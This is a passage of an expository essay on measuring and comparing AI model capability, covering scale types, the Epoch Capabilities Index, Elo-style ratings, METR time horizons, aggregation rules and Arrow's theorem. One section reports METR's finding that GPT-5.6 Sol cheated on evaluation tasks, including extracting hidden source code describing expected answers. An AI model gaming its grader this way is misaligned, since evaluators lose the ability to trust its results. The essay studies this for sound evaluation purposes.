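| Ratio | $g = \alpha f$, with $\alpha > 0$ | Length | A is twice as long as B |

Van Rooij's *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons* applies this classification to comparative sentences. "Taller" needs only an order, but "twice as tall" needs a ratio scale. Length has one because when we lay two sticks end to end, their lengths add. We have no such operation for ability, since nobody knows how to join two equally capable models into one that is, by definition, twice as capable.

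"Twice as capable" therefore usually fails the test. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 tasks and model B solves 40. It is correct to say that A solved twice as many tasks on this benchmark. But if we add 100 easy tasks that both models solve, the scores become 180 and 140, and A's score is only about 1.3 times B's, even though neither model has changed.

"10 points better" means nothing until we know the scale. Temperature works the same way, since a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. "Progress has sped up" compares one gain with another, so it needs at least an interval scale. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, squaring them is equally valid, which gives 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots instead gives 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and progress seems to slow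 down.

### Points, errors and odds

Even with ordinary percentages, we can describe the size of an improvement in several ways. Suppose one model improves from 90% to 95% and another from 45% to 50%:

| | 90% to 95% | 45% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +5 | +5 |
| Tasks solved | +5.6% | +11.1% |
| Tasks failed | -50% | -9.1% |
| Log-odds | +0.75 | +0.20 |

The gains are equal in points. The second is twice as large if we count the relative increase in solved tasks, but the first is much larger if we count the relative fall in errors. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

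$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A company that pays a fixed amount to correct each failure saves the same in both cases, so it should compare models by percentage points. Someone who wants a model to run unattended cares about the number of tasks per failure. The first improvement raises that number from 10 to 20, and the second only from 1.8 to 2.

Log-odds are useful for comparing gains on easy and hard tests, for reasons that depend on the statistical models described below, but they exaggerate small differences near the top. Going from 98% to 99% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, as much as going from 33% to 50%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 98% and 99% are five tasks apart, and a few faulty tasks could account for the whole difference.

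### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare people who sat exams of different difficulty. Item response theory solves it by estimating people's abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In a common version, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly are $a(\theta - b)$, where $\theta$ is the person's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates more able people from less able ones.

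The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\left(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\right), \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when $C_m = D_b$. Two models can be compared even if they weren't run on the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models link their results.

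The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit isn't really true. It also treats each benchmark as one question with a fractional score, so a benchmark split into two similar halves would count double.

The scale's zero and unit are conventions. We can add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or divide them all by 10 and multiply the slopes by 10, without changing any predicted score. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in its published index.

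"GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is therefore meaningless, even though GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. On the paper's original scale, the models score 2.65 and 1.81, a difference of 46%. Comparisons between gaps are safer. Ho and colleagues describe o1-mini as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. It is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the paper's units and 46% of the way in a table of index values from Epoch AI. The two percentages differ slightly because they come from different sets of results, not because of the units.

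A gap of ten points predicts different things on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's table includes three models that are almost exactly ten points apart, with their scores on a set of competition mathematics problems (OTIS Mock AIME) and on the 2025 version of FrontierMath's easier tiers:

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Grok-3 mini (high) | 140.1 | 78% | 6% |
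| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

On FrontierMath, the first ten index points add 5 percentage points to the score and the next ten add 19. In log-odds, these gains are about 1.8 and 1.7, nearly equal, as the formula predicts. On the competition problems, the log-odds gains are 3.9 and 0.6, so the formula fits these three models badly there. Claude Opus 4 also has an index value of about 140 but scored only 60% on the competition problems. The index gives an expected score, and individual models can score far above or below it.

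According to Epoch AI, a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true only if we measure capability the way the formula does. If we replaced each capability $C$ with $2^{C/10}$, did the same for the difficulties, and rewrote the formula to match, it would predict exactly the same scores, but the step from 140 to 150 would be twice as big as the step from 130 to 140. We couldn't use benchmark results to determine which version measures "real" capability. The usual version has the advantage that equal steps add equal log-odds on any given benchmark.

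Once we accept the usual version, "progress has sped up" is a meaningful claim. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. Changing the scale's zero or unit would not change that ratio. Whether progress did speed up is less certain, because their method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. In a later analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That compares two kinds of model, so it supports reasoning models as an explanation for faster progress more directly than it shows a change over time.

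### Ratings from votes

The usual statistical model for turning pairwise votes like Chatbot Arena's into ratings, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor a strength $\pi$. The probability that A wins against B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

If voters prefer A to B with odds of 2 to 1 and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, the rating model predicts that they will prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1. This could be wrong if, for example, C is good at exactly the jokes that A tells badly. The rating model also assumes that a competitor's strength is the same in every vote, but voters may prefer one AI for poems and another for code. The ratings then depend on how many people ask for poems and how many ask for code.

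Leaderboards usually convert the strengths into ratings $R$ on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The number 400 and the average rating are conventions, so a model rated 1,500 isn't 25% better than one rated 1,200. But once we know that the scale uses 400, every gap has a definite meaning. A model that is 10 points ahead should win 51.4% of votes, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,010 or 1,500 and 1,510. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. (These figures leave out ties, which leaderboards handle in different ways.)

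Ten points on Chatbot Arena is therefore a tiny lead, while ten points on the ECI can separate a model that fails nearly all of a benchmark from one that solves most of it. Unlike the ECI, Chatbot Arena rates models by which answers visitors prefer, and visitors don't always prefer an answer because it's correct.

### METR's time horizon

Most readers have no feeling for a log-odds unit or an index point, but they know what an hour of work is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, therefore measures models in time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

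1. It pays professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50%, or through 80% for the 80% horizon.

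METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve for a task of length $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\left(\beta (\ln h - \ln t)\right)$$

The 50% horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values that make the observed results most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. For the 80% horizon, the formula gives

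$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Time has a natural zero, so "A's horizon is twice B's" stays true whether we measure in minutes or hours. But that doesn't mean A is twice as capable. According to Epoch AI, doubling the horizon corresponded to about 5 points on the ECI when the index launched. So a 10-point lead and a horizon four times as long could describe the same difference.

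### When the 80% horizon reverses the order

Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and model B has one of 120 minutes, but A's curve is shallower. Let $s = \beta \ln 2$ be the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length, with $s = 0.5$ for A and $s = 1$ for B. The 80% horizons are

$$t_{80}(A) = 240 \times 2^{-1.386/0.5} \approx 35 \text{ minutes}$$

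$$t_{80}(B) = 120 \times 2^{-1.386/1} \approx 46 \text{ minutes}$$

where 1.386 is the log-odds of 80%. A's horizon is twice B's at 50% but about a quarter shorter at 80%. The curves cross at one hour:

| Task length | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 38% | 12% |

B is the better choice for someone with many short tasks, and A is better for someone with long tasks whose results are easy to check. The claim "A's time horizon is twice as long" would mislead the first person unless it included the success rate.

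Real models can have curves as shallow as A's. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, raised the 50% horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. A journalist could report from the December results either that Opus 4.5 can handle tasks of nearly five hours or that it can handle tasks of less than half an hour.

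However, the slopes are hard to estimate. METR tried giving every model the same slope, and this version predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard version did. With equal slopes, the model with the longer 50% horizon always has the longer 80% horizon too. Some reversals may therefore come from errors in the estimated slopes.

A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Anyone who compared only the 50% horizons would conclude that the model had got worse, though its results were at least as good on every task.

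### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A horizon also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
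|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The Decoder points out that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol's estimate is therefore below Mythos's or far above it, depending on how we treat cheating.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if a user would have to throw the work away. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so this can underestimate its capability. Harding and Sharadin's protocol, which discards outputs that aren't attempts at the task, would favour the second row. But discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how often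 the model gets a pass from the grader, which is a different ability from doing the task.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. Saying that the horizon lies "between 11 and 270 hours" would suggest too much certainty, because that range reflects only the choice of rule, not the error in each estimate.

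### What a horizon doesn't tell us

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, which METR uses to measure difficulty, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a 2-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 2-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

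The human in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because a program can score them and the instructions are complete. Models did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but different horizons in other activities, such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

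One of the main researchers behind the original study thinks many people overstate the metric's precision, partly because the task times are themselves estimates (METR, 2026). METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that METR's own estimates are within a factor of four. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR labels horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

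*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post also suggests that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. That is probably right for ranking two models on the same tasks, since both measures use the same passes and failures. The horizon's advantage is that readers can relate it to work they know.

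*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, even though Sonnet was obviously better. Overlap alone is weak evidence that METR can't tell the two models apart, because a paired comparison would be more precise. But the intervals are very wide, often a factor of two in each direction. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a member of the study team acknowledges that the metric uses data inefficiently. The team chose it because people can interpret it, and made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

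The choice of unit also affects whether progress "has sped up". According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. At a constant doubling time, a horizon of one hour grows by one hour in the first seven months and by two hours in the next seven. Progress measured in hours therefore speeds up even when the doubling time is constant, while progress measured in doublings speeds up only if the doubling time gets shorter. A claim that the doubling time has shortened is more informative, but it needs better data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's data aren't good enough to tell different shapes of trend apart. METR's reply addresses a narrower question, saying that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola for models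 released up to March 2025.

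## Ranking models whose strengths differ

A time horizon or an index value ranks every model on a single scale. But if one model is better at mathematics and another at professional assignments, neither is "more capable overall" until somebody decides how much each ability counts. Philosophers disagree about whether such a decision reveals a fact about the models or only replaces a question that has no answer with a different question.

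### How the weights decide

Suppose two models have these scores, all in per cent:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 68 |

An aggregation rule combines scores or rankings in several respects into one overall ranking. The most common rule is a weighted average. With equal weights, B leads 71 to 70. If coding counts for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, A leads 72.5 to 70.75.

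We can work out exactly when A leads. Let $w_c$, $w_m$ and $w_w$ be the weights of coding, mathematics and writing, which add up to 1. A leads if

$$10\,w_c - 15\,w_m + 2\,w_w > 0$$

Since $w_w = 1 - w_c - w_m$, this is the same as

$$w_m < \frac{2 + 8\,w_c}{17}$$

If coding gets a third of the weight, A leads only if mathematics gets less than about 27%. If coding gets half, A still leads with mathematics at up to 35%.

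A is determinately better than B if it is ahead under every admissible weighting, meaning every weighting that someone could use without misusing the word "capable". Suppose a software company accepts any weighting that gives coding at least 50% and mathematics at most 30%. A's lead changes at a constant rate as weight moves from one ability to another, so its smallest value must be at a corner of that range, and the company only has to check the corners. The lead is smallest, at 0.9 points, when coding gets 50%, mathematics 30% and the third ability 20%, so A is determinately better for this company.

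If every weighting is admissible, including those that put all the weight on one ability, A has to be ahead in every ability to rank above B. This requirement is called dominance, and it is often too strict. Suppose an improved version of A scores 82, 74 and 71. It is still one point behind B in mathematics, so it doesn't dominate B, but it leads under every weighting that gives mathematics less than 75% of the weight. Few people would want to give mathematics more than that when comparing general-purpose models.

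The same calculation applies to Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 was 14.6 points behind on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 6.8 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam. If only these two tests mattered, the statement would be false for anyone who gave mathematics less than about 32% of the weight.

### When the comparative itself is vague

When a single score determines whether a model can reason, "can reason" is vague but "better at reasoning" is precise. When several scores determine it, the comparison can be vague too. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue this in *Multidimensional Adjectives* for words like "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on how someone does in several respects.

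Their main example is a sorites series. Bill has great muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. Suzy 1, Suzy 2 and so on all have equally good muscles and bones, though somewhat worse than Bill's. Suzy 1's heart is worse than Bill's, each later Suzy has a slightly better heart than the one before, and the last Suzy's heart is much better than Bill's. Suzy 1 isn't as healthy as Bill, while the last Suzy is. But it is hard to believe that one tiny improvement to the heart makes the difference, and many of the middle Suzys are borderline cases of "at least as healthy as Bill".

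We can build the same series from model A by keeping its mathematics and writing scores at 60 and 70 and raising its coding score one point at a time. A overtakes B once its coding score passes 83 if the three scores are weighted equally, or 76.5 if coding counts for half. If both weightings are admissible, the actual A, which scores 80 in coding, is a borderline case of "more capable than B".

On D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account, the context excludes some aggregation rules and leaves the others admissible. A comparison is determinately true if it is true under all the admissible rules, determinately false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. This resembles supervaluationism, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden don't commit to that theory and think an epistemicist could use the same framework.

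The admissible rules can differ in more than their weights:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | B leads, 71 to 70 |
| Average in which coding counts for half | A leads, 72.5 to 70.75 |
| Number of abilities in which the model is ahead | A leads, 2 to 1 |
| Number of abilities with a score of at least 65 | B leads, 3 to 2 |
| Lowest score | B leads, 68 to 60 |
| Geometric mean of the error rates | Tie at 28.8% |

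Some of these rules are easier to defend than others. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object to counting the abilities that meet a threshold, because two people can meet the same thresholds even if one of them does better in every respect. Ranking models by their lowest score suits a buyer who needs a model without serious weaknesses, but it ignores all the other scores. Ruling out the bad rules narrows the range of answers, though more than one rule will probably survive.

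### Incomparable, on a par or just unclear

Some philosophers think that in such cases there is no fact about which is better overall. Hans Kamp imagined that Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems. We count both abilities as signs of cleverness, but we have no agreed way of weighing them. Kamp concluded that neither "Smith is cleverer" nor "Jones is cleverer" is true. Derek Parfit made a similar point about pains that differ greatly in both length and intensity.

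The small-improvement argument is meant to rule out the possibility that Smith and Jones are equally clever. In Ruth Chang's version, a career as a clarinettist seems neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. If the two careers were equally good, adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary would make that career better than the lawyer's, which is hard to accept. So they aren't equally good either. Chang thinks such careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Others say they are incomparable.

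For models, the argument would go like this:

1. Neither A nor B is more capable than the other.
2. A with one extra point in writing is more capable than A.
3. A with one extra point in writing is still not more capable than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally capable.

Someone who thinks that "more capable" is vague has a good reply. On any weighted average that gives writing some weight, the first premise is true only if A and B tie. But then the extra point puts A ahead, so the third premise is false. No such weighting makes all the premises true, although each may look plausible because we aren't sure which weighting to use.

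John Broome tried to show that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2023) states his principle as follows: if $y$ is not more $F$ than $x$, and it isn't determinately false that $x$ is more $F$ than $y$, then $x$ is more $F$ than $y$. Suppose some of the Suzys are incomparable with Bill, and the boundary between them and the Suzys who are healthier than Bill is vague. A Suzy at that boundary is clearly not less healthy than Bill, but it is unclear whether she is healthier. Broome's principle implies that she is healthier, so it isn't unclear after all, and the boundary can't be vague.

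Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome's conclusion but reject the principle. Their counterexample is a bronze statue onto which someone is soldering a new crown, at a moment when it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is unclear whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. It would then follow that only some of the crown is part of the statue, which is absurd.

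Dorr and colleagues base their own argument on ordinary inferences. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better" seems valid, and so does "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, so Kyle's is at least as good." If two papers could be incomparable, both inferences could have a true premise and a false conclusion. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation of why the inferences seem valid is that, on any one meaning of "good", any two things that can be assessed for goodness are comparable, though the comparison may still be vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's framework is neutral about this, but they are also sympathetic to comparability.

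I find the reply to the small-improvement argument more persuasive than the evidence from ordinary inferences, since people may only have learned those inferences from cases where comparison is easy. Each view has different consequences for an evaluator who has to report on A and B:

| View | What holds of A and B | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| "More capable" is vague | Some admissible rules favour A and others B | Which weightings favour which model |
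| A and B are incomparable or on a par | Neither is more capable, and they aren't equal | The separate scores, without an overall order |
| A and B are comparable | One is more capable or they are equal, even if nobody can tell which | The separate scores, and that the overall order is unclear |

The choice of view can affect which model to buy. If A and B were equally capable, a small discount on A would be a good reason to buy it. If they are on a par, or if it is unclear which is better, a small discount does no more to settle the choice than an extra point on a writing score does.

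It also affects how much we can rely on Anthropic's statement about Opus 5. To apply the earlier risk judgement, a reader has to start from "Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5" and infer "Fable 5 is at least as capable as Opus 5". Dorr and colleagues accept inferences of this kind. But if the two models are incomparable, the first sentence is true and the second is false. Even if the inference is valid, Opus 5 could be better at the one ability that makes a model dangerous, so a risk assessment should compare that ability directly.

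### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid choosing weights is to treat each benchmark as a voter. Every benchmark ranks the models, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can have a short list of attractive properties. For models and benchmarks, the properties are:

1. The rule uses only the order of the models on each benchmark, not the size of the gaps.
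2. The result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
3. The rule works for every possible pattern of rankings.
4. If one model is ahead of another on every benchmark, it is ahead overall.
5. The overall order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.
6. No single benchmark decides every comparison regardless of the others.

If there are at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule has all six properties.

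Majority voting fails the second. It ranks A above B because A scores higher in coding and writing. If we add a model C that scores 65 in coding and mathematics and 72 in writing, B beats C in coding and mathematics, and C beats A in mathematics and writing. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Because of this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, a majority vote can't identify a best model.

We could instead rank models by win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. This never produces a cycle, but it fails the fifth property. With only A and B in the table, A wins two of the three comparisons and B wins one. Suppose we add two weaker models, D with scores of 50, 65 and 50, and E with 55, 70 and 55. A beats both in coding and writing but loses to both in mathematics, while B beats both in everything. B now wins 7 of its 9 comparisons and A wins 6, so B ranks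 above A even though neither model's scores have changed.

### Three ways out

The first solution is to use the size of the gaps between scores, as an average does. In *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues compared averages with voting rules on GLUE, an older set of language tests, using results for 30 systems. They started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. Adding a system never changed the order of the first two under the average, but it did so about eight times per run under the Borda rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking. The rules also produced different final orders. Replacing the average with another rule raised the human baseline by up to 13 places.

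An average works only if a point on one benchmark is worth a definite amount on another. If the mathematics benchmark reported results out of 1,000 instead of 100, A would score 600 on it and B 750, and B would have the higher average even if coding counted for half. Some leaderboards do mix scales. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, where most results were accuracies but GDPval, a test of professional work, had an Elo rating. Zhu therefore rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

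Standardising the scores removes the difference in units, but the standard deviation depends on which models are in the table. Adding several models that are very bad at mathematics increases the standard deviation in mathematics, so each point there counts for less. New models can therefore change the order of the existing ones, which can't happen with a plain average. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the standard deviations once, from a fixed group of models.

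D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss multiplying scores instead of adding them when the scales have a natural zero, as length does. Changing the unit of one scale then doesn't affect the ranking, but the choice of what to multiply still can. B has the higher geometric mean of success rates, 70.9% to 69.5%, while the geometric means of the error rates are exactly equal.

The second option is to give up the complete ranking. A cautious evaluator could rank one model above another only if it is at least as good on every benchmark and better on at least one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this leaves far too many pairs unranked. An evaluator can rank more pairs by ignoring weightings that nobody would defend and counting a model as determinately better if it is better on all the others. But people first have to agree on which weightings to include.

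The third option is to drop the requirement that a method handle every possible pattern of rankings, since real benchmarks don't produce them all. If the patterns that do occur are orderly enough, majority voting can satisfy the other conditions.

### Cycles and flips in real results

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such order in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The "voters" are different measures of a model's performance on one subject, such as accuracy, speed and answer length, rather than different abilities. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody would choose between them today, but the results are still a useful test of the voting rules.

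On the subject Formal Logic, they found this cycle:

| | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Bytes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

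Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched every group of three models and three measures, so each subject offered thousands of chances to find one. Across 198,702 combinations of a subject, a set of models and a set of measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. Cycles were more common when only one of three measures concerned accuracy and the other two concerned time and length, but even then 80.8% of the rankings were consistent.

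They also tested the effect of adding one model to a table that ranks 15 models by their average place. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the addition could change the order of two models already in the table. On High School World History, Claude 3 Opus was third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, before Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved Opus down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5. Opus fell to fifth overall, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

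Anyone who runs a leaderboard that ranks by average place should therefore check whether either model has new results before announcing that one has "overtaken" the other. The developer of GPT-3.5 could benefit from submitting a weak model that lands between its own model and a competitor's.

### When majority voting works

Majority voting can't produce a cycle if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models along a line so that each measure has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. On the subject Human Aging, for example, the three measures ranked three OpenAI models like this:

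| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked when the models are ordered GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, which means that no measure ranks GPT-4-0613 last. So GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other two models on two of the three measures.

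Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 1,426 of them (40.9%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. This is a strict test, since a combination fails if even one subject does. But the easiest cases contribute a lot to the total. When all the measures were versions of accuracy, differing only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, 99% of combinations passed, compared with 33% when at least one measure concerned time or length. With random tie-breaking, the overall share fell to about 30%.

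Single-peaked rankings guarantee a consistent result, but other rankings often produce one too. On OpenML, a collection of 80 data sets for older machine-learning methods, the rankings passed one of the paper's tests for orderly patterns on only four data sets. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, the majority results contained a cycle, but one method beat all the others. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every method outside it. This narrowed the choice on 18 of them.

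A shortlist is often the most useful thing an evaluator can offer. It rules out some models and lets the buyer choose among the rest according to their priorities. Single-peakedness can fail with ordinary scores, as models A, B and C show, but we don't know how often it would hold if we treated coding, mathematics and writing as the voters.

Another weakness of majority voting is that it ignores the size of each lead, whatever the pattern of rankings. It counts A's 2-point lead in writing as much as B's 15-point lead in mathematics. Gordienko and colleagues give important measures several votes, but this still ignores the size of the leads, and somebody has to decide how many votes each measure gets.

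### Diverse benchmarks are less stable

A leaderboard could avoid all these problems by using tests that always agree, but then one test would be enough. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much stability a benchmark loses when its tasks disagree. For $n$ tasks and $m$ models, they define diversity as

$$W = 1 - \frac{12 \sum_{i=1}^{m} (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{n^2 (m^3 - m)}$$

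where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s places on all the tasks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order. For A, B and C it is 1, because each of them comes first once, second once and third once.

They measure instability by how far a ranking can move after changes that shouldn't matter. For rankings based on places or win rates, they add other models. For averages, they add random errors to a task's answer key, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but doesn't change their expected order.

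This can change which model has the higher average, as our first example shows. Suppose 30% of the mathematics problems have wrong answer keys, so that no model gets credit for them. If the faulty problems are typical, A's score falls from 60 to 42 and B's from 75 to 52.5. B is still well ahead in mathematics, but A now leads on the equal-weight average, 64 to 63.5. The faulty problems have shortened the mathematics scale and so reduced the weight of mathematics, without anyone deciding to do so. This could easily happen in practice, given how many faulty tasks the audits of coding and mathematics benchmarks have found.

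Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. In both groups, more diverse benchmarks were less stable. When diversity is plotted against stability, none did better than the straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task and a benchmark that ranks the models at random.

This measure estimates the largest change in rankings that irrelevant alterations can cause, so it doesn't show how much rankings change in an ordinary month. Instability can also be accurate, because if models have different strengths, their overall order depends on small choices, and a stable ranking would hide this. Recalculating the ranking with slightly different weights and reporting which places change is better than removing the unusual tests.

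### One factor behind most of the differences

The best argument for a single ranking is that good models are, to a large extent, good at everything. Zhu used Artificial Analysis's results from 6 July 2026 for 96 configurations (models at particular effort settings) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

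Other recent analyses show the same basic pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90% for five benchmarks, though with only 19 models. The "G" stands for general intelligence, the factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to the paper, that factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation among people.

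If one factor explains most of the differences, most reasonable weightings will produce similar rankings. The factor also helps predict scores on other benchmarks. When Zhu left out one benchmark of paid or practical work at a time, a simple average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in its scores. A buyer whose work isn't on any benchmark therefore has good reason to start with models with high averages.

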